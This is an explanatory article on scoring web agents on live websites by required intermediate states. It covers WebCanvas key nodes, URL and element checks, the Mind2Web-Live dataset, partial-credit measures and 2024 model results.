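# Scoring Web Agents on Live Websites by Required Intermediate States

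## How web agents are tested and why live sites make it hard

A web agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that operates a browser to carry out an instruction in plain language, such as finding a hotel or filling in a rebate form. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a rule for deciding whether an attempt succeeded. That rule is hard to write for a live website because the researchers do not control the site and cannot inspect its servers. One approach is to check whether the agent passed through states that the task requires, such as opening a certain page or applying a certain filter. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of live-site tasks that uses this approach, in response to problems with several older scoring methods.

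### What an agent receives and what it does

One WebCanvas task is to use the review site Yelp to find limousine parking with free Wi-Fi in California City. A person would search Yelp for the service and location, tick a box for free Wi-Fi and read the list. An agent does this in a loop. At each turn, the surrounding software sends the model the instruction and some representation of the current page. The model replies with one action, and the software carries it out in the browser and sends back the new page. Google's developer guide *Computer use* describes this cycle for the company's own models, which receive a prompt and a screenshot and return a click, a scroll or a keystroke. The sequence of pages and actions in one attempt is called the trajectory.

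A web agent can receive a page as a screenshot, which shows the layout as a person would see it, or as text. Browsers convert a page's HTML into a nested structure called the DOM tree, with an object for every element, attribute and piece of text. The DOM is complete but bulky. The pages collected for *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) averaged 1,135 elements. Many agents therefore receive the accessibility tree, which browsers derive from the DOM for screen readers and similar aids. According to *Accessibility tree*, an entry in MDN's reference for web developers, this tree records an element's name, description, role (such as button or list) and state (such as whether a box is ticked).

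*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) also gave every element a number. To press a shop's "Add to Cart" button, an agent answered with the click command and the number 1582. The other actions were hovering, typing, scrolling, switching tabs, going back, and going straight to a URL. That last action complicates scoring because an agent that knows or guesses the right address can skip several clicks that a person would make.

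### URL parameters and element paths

Coded checks on live sites mostly inspect two things, the page's address and the address of an element within the page.

A URL can carry parameters after a question mark. MDN's *URI query* explains that these are usually key-value pairs separated by ampersands, and that servers can use them to filter, search or sort results. In the Yelp task, the free Wi-Fi filter corresponds to a parameter named `attrs` with the value `WiFi.free`. A tester can therefore tell from the URL alone that the filter is on, whether the agent ticked the box or typed the URL directly. However, each site chooses its own parameter names and values, and on some pages clicking or entering something in a form doesn't change the URL.

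In those cases, a test can use the element path, also called a selector, which is the address of a button, link or field in the page's code. Another WebCanvas task is to put all the add-on content for the game Dota 2 into the cart on Steam, an online games store. The path for the relevant button starts at the element with the id `dlc_purchase_action`, then goes to the second box inside it, the link in that box and the text inside the link. The path doesn't include the words on the button. If Steam's developers insert one more box above the button, the path can lead to a different element or to none, even though a shopper would notice no change. *Other locators*, a page in the documentation for the browser-automation tool Playwright, warns against relying on such paths for this reason and recommends using visible text or the element's role instead.

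### Recorded, copied and live sites

Testers have run agents on recorded pages, copied sites and live sites. Recorded pages are snapshots saved while a person did the task. A copied site is a working imitation that the testers host themselves. A live site is the real one, with real users and stock.

| | Recorded pages | Copied site | Live site |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can take its own route | No | Yes | Yes |
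| The tester can restore the starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| The tester can read the site's database | No | Yes | No |
| Content changes without the tester's doing | No | No | Yes |

*WebForge* (2026) describes a trade-off between realism, reproducibility and scale, and finds no existing benchmark that achieves all three. Each older scoring method was developed in a setting that suited it.

### Matching each action to a recorded path

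The original Mind2Web used recorded pages. Deng and colleagues hired workers to propose and demonstrate tasks on 137 real sites, and kept 2,350 of the tasks along with the saved pages and actions. Each action consisted of a target element and an operation, which was clicking, typing or selecting an option. They tested a model by giving it a saved page and the correct actions up to that point, then asking for the next action. A step succeeded if both the element and the operation matched the recording. A task succeeded only if every step did, which was a harsh standard because tasks averaged about seven actions. One of their models got 52.0% of steps right on new tasks from familiar sites and completed 5.2% of those tasks.

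The method is easy to run and repeat because saved pages don't change. But the model never navigates. If it gets step three wrong, it still receives the correct history at step four. The recording also holds only the pages that one worker visited, so an agent that searched Yelp before setting the filter would fail if the worker had set the filter first, even though its route was valid. Deng and colleagues acknowledged this. They accepted equivalent elements on the same page, but finer mismatches remained. *ScribeAgent* (2024) reports that the scoring rejected its agent's choice when the agent picked a functionally identical element nested deeper in the code. It also reports that the agent clicked on a text box before typing in it, while the recordings included only the typing.

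Live sites make all of these problems worse. Step matching works only if the agent sees the same page that was recorded, and that page may no longer exist after a redesign.

### Checking the final answer or the final state

An obvious remedy is to ignore the agent's steps and check only the final result. For tasks that ask a question, the tester can store the right answer in advance. Zhou and colleagues compared answers in three ways: by exact match, by whether the reply contained the required text, and by asking a language model whether two phrasings meant the same thing, so that "2h58min" could match "2 hour 58 minutes".

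Comparing an agent's answer with a stored one works only if the task has an answer that does not change. The list of car parks with free Wi-Fi changes as businesses open and close, and putting a game's add-ons in a cart produces no answer. Some live benchmarks therefore included only questions with stable answers. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a reasonable compromise but notes that it excludes tasks that depend on current information and procedural tasks with no answer string. Checking the answer also reveals little about the attempt. The agent may have found a correct answer through a search engine without using the site, and, as *CAP* (2026) objects, a wrong answer does not show where the attempt failed.

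Many everyday requests have no single right answer. In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a bag under $75 that suits a full day's backpacking. Plenty of bags qualify, and a price rise can disqualify one overnight. Their benchmark therefore specifies requirements instead of a fixed answer, and checks an agent's claims against the current version of the pages it cites. To measure how quickly this evidence goes out of date, they scored the same finished outputs three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30, because the web had changed.

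If testers own the site, they can score tasks that change something by inspecting the result. Zhou and colleagues built WebArena for this purpose in 2023. It contained working versions of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting service and a content-management system, filled with data from real counterparts. A script could reset every site to a known starting state. One task was to post a question asking whether you need a car in New York. The scoring program looked up the latest post, then checked that its URL was in the right forum and its text contained the right words. Any sequence of clicks that produced such a post would pass. Other checks queried a site's database.

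Zhou and colleagues deliberately avoided live sites, citing bot-blocking puzzles and unpredictable changes that would spoil comparisons over time. Using copies limits the variety of sites, because someone has to build and host each one. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) reports that WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes up 89 gigabytes. Copies also don't change as live sites do, so Ishmam and Marino had to build six versions of each of their three sites, in the styles of different eras, to test how agents handle redesigns. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) adds that imitation sites often lack the elaborate date pickers, pop-ups and embedded frames that agents meet on real ones.

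None of this works on Yelp or Steam, because an outside tester can't read their databases or reset them, and a restaurant booking made during a test is a real booking. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial workaround for 153 tasks on 144 live platforms. A person first completes each task and identifies the network request that would commit it, such as the one that submits an order. During the test, software in the browser captures and blocks that request but lets everything else through. The tester can then compare what the agent tried to submit with what the person submitted. This comes close to a final-state check, but it shows only what the site would have received, not what the site would have done with it. It also works only where a single request commits the task. *ClawBench* excludes tasks with several irreversible steps, tasks that require a phone code or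 a real payment with no safe point to intervene, and pure look-up tasks such as the parking search.

### Asking a language model

Testers can also give a language model (an LLM judge) the instruction and a record of the agent's attempt (the trajectory), and the model judges whether the agent completed the task. An LLM judge can accept unexpected routes and needs neither a stored answer nor a database, so it works on live sites without special arrangements.

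Judges' verdicts on whether an agent completed a task are hard to trust. Xue and colleagues tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live sites and built a judge that agreed with human reviewers about 85% of the time, considerably more often than the earlier judges they measured. Akkil and colleagues argue that such judges cannot separate leading agents whose scores differ by a few points. They cite 20 to 40% disagreement with humans on WebVoyager, an older live benchmark, and recommend human review until better judges are available. More recent judges have narrowed the gap in some cases. ClawBench's judge matched human verdicts on 93.46% of tasks for one model but only 84.97% for another, so its reliability depends partly on which model it is judging.

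### Blocks, locations and dates

Some problems on live sites affect an agent's attempt regardless of how it is scored. For example, sites intermittently show CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to keep programs out. Akkil and colleagues audited published results on WebVoyager and found that some teams counted blocked attempts as failures, while others did not report how they handled them.

Sites may also change language, rearrange their menus or cover the page with a consent banner depending on where the visitor appears to be. Pan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-3.5 from three countries. It succeeded on 16.5% of tasks when run from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.65% from the United Kingdom. Repeated runs of the same agent varied by about two percentage points, so the low British figure is unlikely to be due to chance.

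More than 75 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks named a fixed date, and many of those dates have passed. Each team decided for itself which of these tasks to patch or drop. One removed 55 as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues think many were merely hard. OpenAI reported 87% for its Operator agent on WebVoyager, while Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% on their revised version. Sloppy procedure explains only part of that gap, because the revision also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and required the agent to stay on the named site. To keep dates current, Akkil and colleagues use placeholders, such as "20 days from now", that the software fills in on the day of the test. *RMSWeb* (2026) also moves dates forward, and it runs every model in the same period because absolute scores drift as sites change.

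### Checking along the way

A fifth way to score an attempt is to test for intermediate states. The tester picks the few states or actions that every successful route should include, which Pan and colleagues call key nodes, and checks for each one in the browser while the agent works. In the parking task, one check is whether `WiFi.free` appears under `attrs` in the URL, regardless of which steps the agent took or in what order. These checks need no database or stored answer because the URL and the elements the agent acts on are visible in the tester's browser. Checking several states also catches failures that checking only the last page can miss. Pan and colleagues reviewed the 104 test tasks in Mind2Web-Live, the live-site dataset they derived from Mind2Web, and judged that reaching the final key node was enough to establish completion in only 46. However, a person has to decide in advance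 which states are unavoidable, and the checks work only as long as the site keeps its addresses and layout.

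## What a key node is and how one is written

A key node is a step that a task requires whatever path the agent takes. It can be a page the agent must reach or an action it must perform, such as filling in a field or clicking a button. Pan and colleagues give the example of finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent could follow the menus from the home page or use a search engine to go straight to the page of upcoming films. It could then choose the adventure genre and sort the list by popularity, in either order. Every route includes opening the page of upcoming films, choosing the genre and sorting the list, so the task has three key nodes. The home page is not a key node because an agent can skip it.

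The instruction specifies top-rated films, but the key node requires sorting by popularity. Pan and colleagues treat the two as equivalent, though someone else might not. Writing a key node therefore involves interpreting the instruction as well as knowing how the site works.

### Recorded actions, plans and final states

Annotators write key nodes from a recorded path, one person's demonstration of the task. Many recorded actions do not become key nodes. In the Steam task of adding all of Dota 2's add-ons to the cart, the recording includes typing "dota 2" into Steam's search box. WebCanvas' guide for annotators, *How to Define Key Nodes & Evaluation Functions*, omits that step because a person could find the game through Google instead, but it includes opening the game's page because the button for the add-ons is there. Across Mind2Web-Live, the recordings contain 4,550 steps, or about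 8.4 per task, and the annotators wrote 2,439 key nodes, or 4.5 per task.

An agent may also set itself subgoals, but these need not match the key nodes, which annotators fix before the test. Pan and colleagues built an agent that writes a short thought before each action. They asked it to find a track by the musician Ricky Kej on SoundCloud, a music site, that was two to ten minutes long and uploaded within the past year. The text version of the page did not show lengths or dates, so the agent planned to put all of these conditions into the search box. It could carry out that plan perfectly without applying any of SoundCloud's filters, and Pan and colleagues list the attempt among their agent's failures.

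Key nodes also differ from the final state of the site. For the Steam task, a final-state check would look for the add-ons in the cart, while the key-node check detects that the agent pressed the button that adds them. The two checks usually agree, but the key-node check would still pass if Steam responded to the click with an error.

### Targets and matching rules

Each key node needs a test that software can run, which Pan and colleagues call an evaluation function. It consists of a target to inspect and a matching rule for comparing that target with a stored answer.

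The target is the URL, the path of the element the agent acted on, or that element's value. The value is either the text the agent typed into a field or the text on something it clicked.

There are also three matching rules. An exact match requires the target to equal the stored answer, and an include match requires the target to contain it. In a semantic match, a language model follows a short written instruction to judge the target, for example by deciding whether the user is searching for cafés. Pan and colleagues allow seven of the nine combinations of target and rule.

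| Matching rule | URL | Element path | Element value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Include | Yes | No | Yes |
| Semantic | Yes | No | Yes |

The paper doesn't explain why element paths permit only exact matching. One plausible reason is that a fragment of a path, such as the second link in a box, could match dozens of elements on a page. Another is that a path has no everyday meaning for a language model to compare.

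An exact match on a URL seldom compares the whole address. WebCanvas advises annotators against doing so because the same page might appear under another country's domain or without the usual prefix. Annotators can compare a single parameter instead. For example, one task is to browse wall art priced between $25 and $50 at the department store Kohl's. Its price check requires the parameter `CN` to equal `Price:$25 to $50` and ignores the rest of the address.

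For pages without a useful parameter, annotators mostly use an include match on a distinctive part of the address. The Dota 2 page's address contains the fragment `app/570/Dota_2/`, which would still match if the domain changed. The annotator has to choose a fragment specific enough to rule out other pages, since an include match passes on any address that contains the fragment.

### From a recording to a list of checks

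An annotator first does the task with the browser extension iMean Builder turned on. The extension saves each click and entry, along with the element's path, content and position and a screenshot of the page. WebCanvas' *2. Annotation* shows this for the Steam task. The annotator opens Steam, clicks the search box, types the name of the game, follows the link to its page and presses the button that adds all its downloadable content to the cart.

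The annotator then goes through the recorded operations and writes checks only for those the task requires. If an operation's result shows up in the URL, the check tests the URL after the operation, using whichever of the three rules fits. Otherwise, it tests the element. For typing, it can test the text in the field or the field's path. For a click, it can test the element's path or its text.

This procedure produces three checks for the Steam recording. Reaching Steam and opening the game's page are both necessary and show in the URL, so the first gets an include match on the site's address and the second gets the `app/570/Dota_2/` check. The search is unnecessary, so it gets no check. Pressing the button is necessary, but the annotators judged that it needed an element check, so they used an exact match on the button's path.

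Pan and colleagues prefer URL checks because a URL is less likely to change when a site's designers rearrange the page. URL checks also depend less on how the agent works, since an element check requires the agent to use a particular element.

Three annotations from Pan and colleagues' paper illustrate the different kinds of check.

| Task | Target and rule | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find limousine parking with free Wi-Fi in California City on Yelp | URL, include | `WiFi.free` in the parameter `attrs` |
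| Find a large Uniqlo store in Washington with children's and maternity products | Element value, semantic | An instruction to decide whether the search is for Washington D.C. |
| Add all Dota 2 add-ons to the cart on Steam | Element path, exact | `//*[@id="dlc_purchase_action"]/div[2]/a/span` |

The Yelp check uses an include match because `attrs` can hold several filters. If the agent also filtered for open places, an exact match on `WiFi.free` would fail even though the Wi-Fi filter was on.

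A semantic match suits the Uniqlo task because people can type the same place in many ways, such as "Washington DC" or "Washington, D.C.". But the instruction contains only the word "Washington", and the annotator decided that it meant the city, not the state. An agent that searched for stores in Seattle would therefore fail the check.

Some annotations would be hard to write without a recording. On the retailer Target's website, the check for black hard-sided carry-on luggage looks for the string `N-4xv2oZ1ffcuZgup4zc5zk7s`. The string contains nothing recognisable as a colour, so the annotator could find it only by applying the filters and copying the resulting address.

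### One task with all of its checks

The published dataset, *Mind2Web Live*, stores each task as an instruction, the length of the recorded path and a list of two to twenty checks. The field `match_function_name` gives the target and the rule, as in `url_included_match`. The field `reference_answer` holds the stored answer, and `key` names the URL parameter to inspect. If `key` is an empty string, the check applies to the whole address. The `url` field keeps an address from the recording to show where the check came from.

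One of these tasks is to find the highest-rated mover in Honolulu on Yelp that can move a vehicle and large appliances and offers virtual consultations. The recorded path has 11 steps, and the annotator wrote seven checks, all on the URL.

| Requirement | Part of the URL | Rule | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be on Yelp | Whole address | Include | `yelp.` |
| Search for movers | `find_desc` | Exact | `Movers` |
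| Search in Honolulu | `find_loc` | Semantic | An instruction to decide whether the place is Honolulu, HI |
| Sort by rating | `sortby` | Exact | `rating` |
| Moves vehicles | `attrs` | Include | `item_vehicle` |
| Moves large appliances | `attrs` | Include | `item_large_appliance` |
| Offers virtual consultations | `attrs` | Include | `offers_virtual_consultations` |

Suppose an agent starts with a Google search, then goes to Yelp and sets the filters before sorting. The person in the recording sorted first. After each action, the software compares the current URL with the checks.

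| Agent's action | Change in the URL | Newly passed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Searches Google for movers on Yelp | Shows a Google results page | None |
| Opens Yelp's home page | Now contains `yelp.` | Be on Yelp |
| Types "Movers" in the search box | None | None |
| Types "Honolulu, HI" and starts the search | Gains `find_desc` and `find_loc` | Search for movers; search in Honolulu |
| Ticks virtual consultations | Gains `attrs` with this filter | Offers virtual consultations |
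| Ticks vehicles | Adds `item_vehicle` to `attrs` | Moves vehicles |
| Ticks large appliances | Adds `item_large_appliance` to `attrs` | Moves large appliances |
| Sorts the list by rating | Gains `sortby=rating` | Sort by rating |

The agent passes all seven checks in eight actions. The Google search only uses up a step. In Pan and colleagues' main experiments, an agent could take up to 1.5 times as many steps as the recorded path, which would be about 16 here. Starting the search satisfies two checks at once, so key nodes do not correspond one-to-one with actions. An agent that knew Yelp's URL parameters could type the finished address and satisfy all seven checks with a single action.

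If the agent stopped before sorting, it would reach six of the seven nodes. It would receive partial credit, but the task as a whole would count as a failure.

If the agent searched for "moving companies", Yelp might well return the same businesses, but the exact match on `Movers` would fail. Another Yelp task in the dataset, about dog-friendly cafés with outdoor seating, uses a semantic match for the same parameter, so an agent could reword its search there. The annotator chooses the matching rule separately for each check, and that choice can determine whether an attempt succeeds.

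The list of checks also ends at the sorted results. It doesn't require the agent to open the page of the highest-rated mover or to report the company's name.

### Checks on buttons and fields

In one task on the website of Delta, an airline, most of the work does not show in the URL. The agent must look up a trip by its ticket number under the name John Green. The first of seven checks requires only that the agent be on Delta's site. Two exact matches on element paths then require the agent to click `#headPrimary3` and `#ui-list-searchOption2`, which appear to open the trip search and select the ticket-number option. Three exact matches on element values require the ticket number, "John" and "Green" in their fields. The last check requires the URL to contain `my-trips/search`, which happens after the agent submits the form.

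Exact matching works well for the three fields because a ticket number has one correct form and the instruction spells out the name. The two clicks are more fragile because they pass only if the agent uses those particular elements and Delta's developers don't change those elements' labels in the code.

The address the annotator recorded for the last check also contains an error code, presumably because the ticket number is made up. The check ignores the code, so an agent can pass the whole task even though Delta finds no trip. This makes sense for a test of whether the agent can fill in the form, since a search for a made-up ticket should fail.

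Element values can also describe a click. In a task about the menu at AMC's dine-in cinemas, the last check is an exact match on the words "View Full Menu". Unlike a check on a path, this one would still work if AMC moved the button, but it would fail if AMC changed the label to "See full menu".

### What a fractional match means

The exact and include rules are plain text comparisons, so they always give the same result for the same text. The semantic rule depends on a language model, which Pan and colleagues prompt with the annotator's instruction and the text from the agent's attempt. The model must return 1 if the two match, 0 if they are unrelated, and a decimal between 0 and 1 if they are related but not identical. It must also explain its answer.

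The examples in the prompt show that the annotator's wording can change the score. "Brooklyn" should receive 0 if the instruction is to decide whether the place *is* New York, but 1 if it is to decide whether the place is *in* New York. The Honolulu check uses the narrower wording, so an agent that searched for movers in Waikiki, a neighbourhood of Honolulu, could fail it.

The decimals are harder to interpret, because an agent either reaches a key node or doesn't, and Pan and colleagues do not state what score counts as reaching it. In their prompt's example of an instruction to search for red clothes, "bright red Clothing" could receive 0.85 and "green Clothes" should receive 0.5. Requiring a 1 would fail an agent that adds the word "bright", although everything it finds may well be red, while accepting 0.5 would pass an agent that searches for the wrong colour.

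A cut-off of 0.7 would separate these two cases, but it might not work for others. The score measures how closely two pieces of text are related, and closely related text can still break a requirement. A person who asked for red clothes would count green ones as wrong. The prompt's examples are also inconsistent. Brooklyn is related to New York but receives 0 because it isn't the whole city, while green clothes receive half marks despite being the wrong colour.

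Testers could instead add the fraction to the agent's partial score, so that a search for green clothes would earn half a node. That would measure progress more finely, but they would still need a cut-off to decide whether the agent had completed the task. Comparing two agents on tasks with semantic checks therefore requires using the same cut-off and judging model for both.

### How Pan and colleagues built Mind2Web-Live

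Pan and colleagues applied this method to tasks from Mind2Web, the older dataset of recorded pages. They excluded tasks that mentioned specific dates or times, then selected 780 of the others: 601 at random from the training set and all 179 from the part of the test set that contains new tasks on familiar sites.

The annotators retried each task on the live site and dropped 96 that no longer applied because the sites had changed since the original recordings. They dropped another 142 because the instruction was ambiguous or because they could not clearly define the key nodes, so the remaining tasks are ones that suit the method. They also reworded the instructions for 51 tasks. The final dataset has 542 tasks, 438 for training and 104 for testing.

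None of the tasks requires a login, involves personal information or includes an irreversible action. An agent may put something in a cart, for example, but does not pay. These limits let evaluators run the tests repeatedly on real sites without creating orders or bookings that someone would have to cancel. The limits also exclude much of what people might want an agent to do.

Several of the paper's authors and five senior computer science undergraduates made up the annotation team. All of them were trained to identify key nodes. Annotators earned a payment for each completed task, with bonuses for high-quality work, and the team met regularly to discuss difficult cases. One person annotated each task, and two others then reviewed the key nodes separately.

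This process should catch a mistyped parameter or a check on the wrong button. It is less likely to reveal that another person would have chosen different key nodes, because the reviewers started from an existing list. Measuring that would require two people to annotate the same task independently.

iMeanAI, the company behind the project, released the *Mind2Web-Live* dataset under a licence that lets others reuse and adapt it with credit. The dataset originally consisted of one training file and one test file, both dated 28 May 2024. iMeanAI's later listing, last updated on 31 October 2024, has 646 rows. That is 104 more than the dataset's 542 tasks, and the test set has 104 tasks, so the listing may count the test tasks twice. Anyone who trains an agent on the data should check for this, because the agent could otherwise learn from the tasks later used to test it.

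### Later changes to the software

The first version of WebCanvas could check where an agent went and what it clicked or typed, but not what it reported to the user, a serious limitation for tasks that ask for information. For example, one Mind2Web-Live task is to find the score of the 2020 Super Bowl on the NFL website. Its four checks require the agent to reach the site, the scores section, the right year and the right round of the play-offs, so an agent could pass them all and still report the wrong score.

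In August 2024, Pan and colleagues added support for checking the information an agent saves during a task and its final answer. A tester can now, for example, require the agent both to open the right page and to report the right score. The update did not automatically add such checks to existing tasks, so the Super Bowl task still has only its four URL checks.

A second change was to how the software detects clicks. Pan and colleagues' original agent picked elements from a numbered list, as agents did in WebArena. The software converted the chosen number into an element path, which it could use both to perform the click and to run the check. But some agents work from screenshots and click at a position on the screen, so they could press the right button without giving the software a path to compare.

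The version released on 26 December 2024 solves this with JavaScript event listeners, according to a copy of the project's release notes on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. An event listener is code that runs when something happens in the page, such as a click or a change to a field. The browser can therefore record which element was clicked, whether the agent chose it by number or by position, so testers can apply the same checks to both kinds of agent.

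The same version can run agents in browsers hosted by Browserbase, a cloud service, so that different teams can test under more similar conditions. The software also lets a person step in during an attempt, for example to get past a CAPTCHA. This helps show what the agent can do when nothing blocks it, but the result is not comparable with that of an agent that worked alone.

On a conference poster, Pan and colleagues described their method as "static rule based evaluation for now". A static check cannot adjust to conditions on the day of the test. Their example is an instruction to book a flight to Hawaii next month if the weather is good. A fixed list of key nodes would penalise an agent that rightly decided not to book because the forecast was bad. The December release notes still list adaptive checks as future work.

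## Turning key nodes into a score: partial credit and its averages

Pan and colleagues score agents with four measures. The step score is one point for each key node the agent reached. The completion rate is the share of key nodes it reached, so an agent gets partial credit for an unfinished task. The task success rate is the share of tasks in which the agent reached every key node. The efficiency score is the number of steps the agent took divided by the number of key nodes it reached, so lower is better.

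The Yelp task of finding a mover in Honolulu has seven key nodes. An agent that reaches all of them in eight actions has a step score of 7, a completion rate of 100% and an efficiency score of 8/7, or 1.14. If it stops just before sorting the list by rating, it has reached six nodes in seven actions, so its completion rate is 86% and its efficiency score is 7/6, or 1.17.

The efficiency score can be misleading on its own. An agent that went straight to Yelp's home page and gave up would have taken one step and reached one node, giving it a score of 1.00, which is better than the scores of both attempts above. An attempt that reaches no nodes has no efficiency score, because the calculation would divide by zero.

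### Pooling the nodes or averaging the tasks

Two ways of calculating a completion rate over many tasks can give quite different answers. Suppose an agent reaches all three nodes of a short task and three of the nine nodes of a long one.

| | Nodes reached | Completion rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short task | 3 of 3 | 100% | Yes |
| Long task | 3 of 9 | 33% | No |
| Both, pooling the nodes | 6 of 12 | 50% | 1 of 2 tasks (50%) |
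| Both, averaging the tasks | – | 67% | 1 of 2 tasks (50%) |

Pooling gives every node the same weight, so a task with nine nodes counts three times as much as a task with three. Averaging gives every task the same weight, so a node in the short task counts three times as much as a node in the long one. The two rates differ whenever an agent's performance depends on the length of the task:

pooled rate = task average + (covariance of node count and task completion rate ÷ mean node count)

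The covariance is negative if the agent does worse on longer tasks. Here it is −1 and the mean node count is 6, so the pooled rate is about 17 percentage points (1/6) below the task average.

Pan and colleagues describe the completion rate only as "the proportional scoring of Step Scores", which fits either calculation. They found that agents do worse on more complex tasks, so pooling would probably give the lower figure. Anyone who recalculates their results or compares them with another team's needs to know which calculation produced them.

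Later benchmarks tend to be explicit about how they average scores, and they usually average over tasks. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gives every task equal weight. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) defines its progress rate as the average share of subgoals an agent achieves per task. It also has a version that takes the best of several attempts at each task. This measures what an agent can do with retries, so the results are not comparable with averages over single attempts.

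### The 2024 results

Pan and colleagues ran six language models three times each on the 104 test tasks of Mind2Web-Live. The table gives the mean of the three runs, followed by the standard deviation. All six models are long out of date, but the results still show how the measures behave.

| Model | Completion rate (%) | Task success rate (%) | Steps per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.8 ± 3.04 | 23.1 ± 1.11 | 2.5 ± 0.3 |
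| DeepSeek-V2 | 41.2 ± 3.59 | 18.3 ± 3.47 | 4.4 ± 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 40.3 ± 1.46 | 14.4 ± 1.47 | 3.5 ± 0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 40.2 ± 0.38 | 16.5 ± 2.00 | 3.0 ± 0.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 37.2 ± 1.51 | 17.3 ± 4.00 | 4.8 ± 0.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 35.3 ± 3.16 | 13.4 ± 1.57 | 4.7 ± 0.3 |

GPT-4 led on all three measures. For comparison, the recorded paths average about 1.9 steps per key node across the whole dataset.

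Below first place, the order depends on the measure. Claude 3 Opus had a higher completion rate than Mixtral but a lower success rate. This reversal could be chance, since the two models' success rates were only three points apart and Mixtral's varied by four points between runs. In a larger list of 18 models, Qwen2-72B had a higher completion rate than Claude 3 Haiku (40.9% to 33.4%) but a lower success rate (15.4% to 16.3%). Haiku's lead in success, though, amounts to about one task out of 104.

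### Dollars per node

Steps are a poor guide to cost because a step with one model can cost many times more than a step with another. In August 2024, Pan and colleagues added a measure that divides the money spent on the language model by the number of key nodes reached. They published these results on the same test set:

| Model | Completion rate (%) | Task success rate (%) | Dollars per node |
|---|---|---|---|
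| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 28.8 | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.8 | 24.0 | 0.174 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.8 | 20.2 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.9 | 21.2 | 0.004 |
| GPT-3.5 | 42.5 | 17.3 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini reached fewer key nodes than GPT-4o, but each node it reached cost about 1/35 as much. The team's conference poster, *WebCanvas poster icml*, describes the smaller model as more than 30 times as cost-efficient.

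A user who needs completed tasks would care more about the cost per completed task than the cost per node. Multiplying the cost per node by the average number of nodes reached per task, then dividing by the success rate, gives an estimate. GPT-4o cost 54% more per node than GPT-3.5 but only about 12% more per completed task, because a larger share of the nodes it reached belonged to tasks it completed.

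### What lies between completion and success

GPT-4's completion rate of 48.8% combines full credit for the tasks it finished with partial credit for those it failed. If the rate is an average over tasks, the 23.1% of tasks that GPT-4 finished contributed 23.1 points. The other 25.7 points came from the 76.9% that it failed, so it reached an average of about a third of the nodes in those, rather than half. By the same calculation, Claude 3 Opus reached about 30% of the nodes in the tasks it failed and Mixtral about 24%. Opus's lead over Mixtral in completion rate came entirely from getting further in the tasks it failed.

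The unevenness also shows in how many tasks GPT-4 finished. If it had a 48.8% chance of reaching each node, independently of the others, it would finish a task with *n* nodes with probability 0.488ⁿ. For the average of 4.5 nodes per task, that is about 4%. GPT-4's actual completion rate was almost six times as high.

The 4% estimate is too low because node counts vary between tasks. Tasks with few nodes are much easier to finish by chance, and they raise the expected success rate by more than long tasks lower it. If half the tasks had two nodes and half had seven, the average would still be 4.5, but the expected success rate would be 12%. The dataset's tasks have between two and twenty nodes, so the most favourable mix with that average would contain only two-node and twenty-node tasks, giving 20.5%. Even this unrealistic mix falls below GPT-4's 23.1%. The test tasks might average fewer nodes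 than the full dataset, but even with this kind of mix, they would need to average about 2.5 to reach 23.1%.

Differences in difficulty between the nodes of one task don't explain the result either. An agent with a 90% chance at one node and a 10% chance at another averages 50% but reaches both only 9% of the time, compared with 25% if it had a 50% chance at each.

GPT-4's passes must therefore have clustered, with many in some tasks and few in others. One likely reason is that some tasks and sites were easier than others. Pan and colleagues report that agents did better on entertainment tasks than on shopping or travel. A second is that nodes depend on one another. An agent that never finds the right page cannot set the filters on it, and one that opens the right URL may satisfy several checks at once. The scores don't show how much each reason contributed.

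### What a success rate hides

The main argument for partial credit is that a success rate treats very different failures as equal. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, points out that pass/fail scoring gives zero both to an agent that makes no meaningful progress and to one that misses only a final verification step. The benchmark therefore averages 27.25 checkpoints per task.

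The problem is worst when agents are weak or tasks are hard, because most success rates are then close to zero. *AgentBoard* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the progress rate to address this. For most of their tasks, Ma and colleagues divided the goal into equally weighted subgoals. For putting a clean egg in a microwave, for example, the subgoals are opening the fridge, taking the egg, washing it and putting it in the microwave. The progress rate after each turn is the highest share of subgoals that the agent has matched so far, so opening the fridge raises it from 0 to 25%. For tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet, they instead measured how similar the agent's work was to the finished product, which is easy to do for such tasks. They also compared the progress rates with human ratings of 60 attempts for each type of task.

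Pan and colleagues' results show how partial credit can reveal differences that success rates miss. On a sample of 40 test tasks, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each succeeded on four. When attempts that missed a single node also counted, GPT-3.5 passed seven tasks and GPT-4 passed ten. GPT-4 also had the higher completion rate, at 41.1% compared with 35.4% for GPT-3.5. Forty tasks are too few to settle which model was better.

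More capable agents can still have a success rate of zero on harder tests. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) introduced KNOWS, a benchmark of 110 tasks in which an agent gathers information from the live web and turns it into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Six of the seven agents tested completed none of the tasks. The same six scored from 17.0% to 49.5% on one partial measure, so partial credit was the only way to rank them.

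However, partial credit does not always separate weak agents better than success rate does. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, reports the same partial score of 26% for ChatGPT Search, OpenAI's Operator and Hugging Face's Open Deep Research, but success rates of 6%, 10% and 11%, respectively.

#### Finding where an attempt failed

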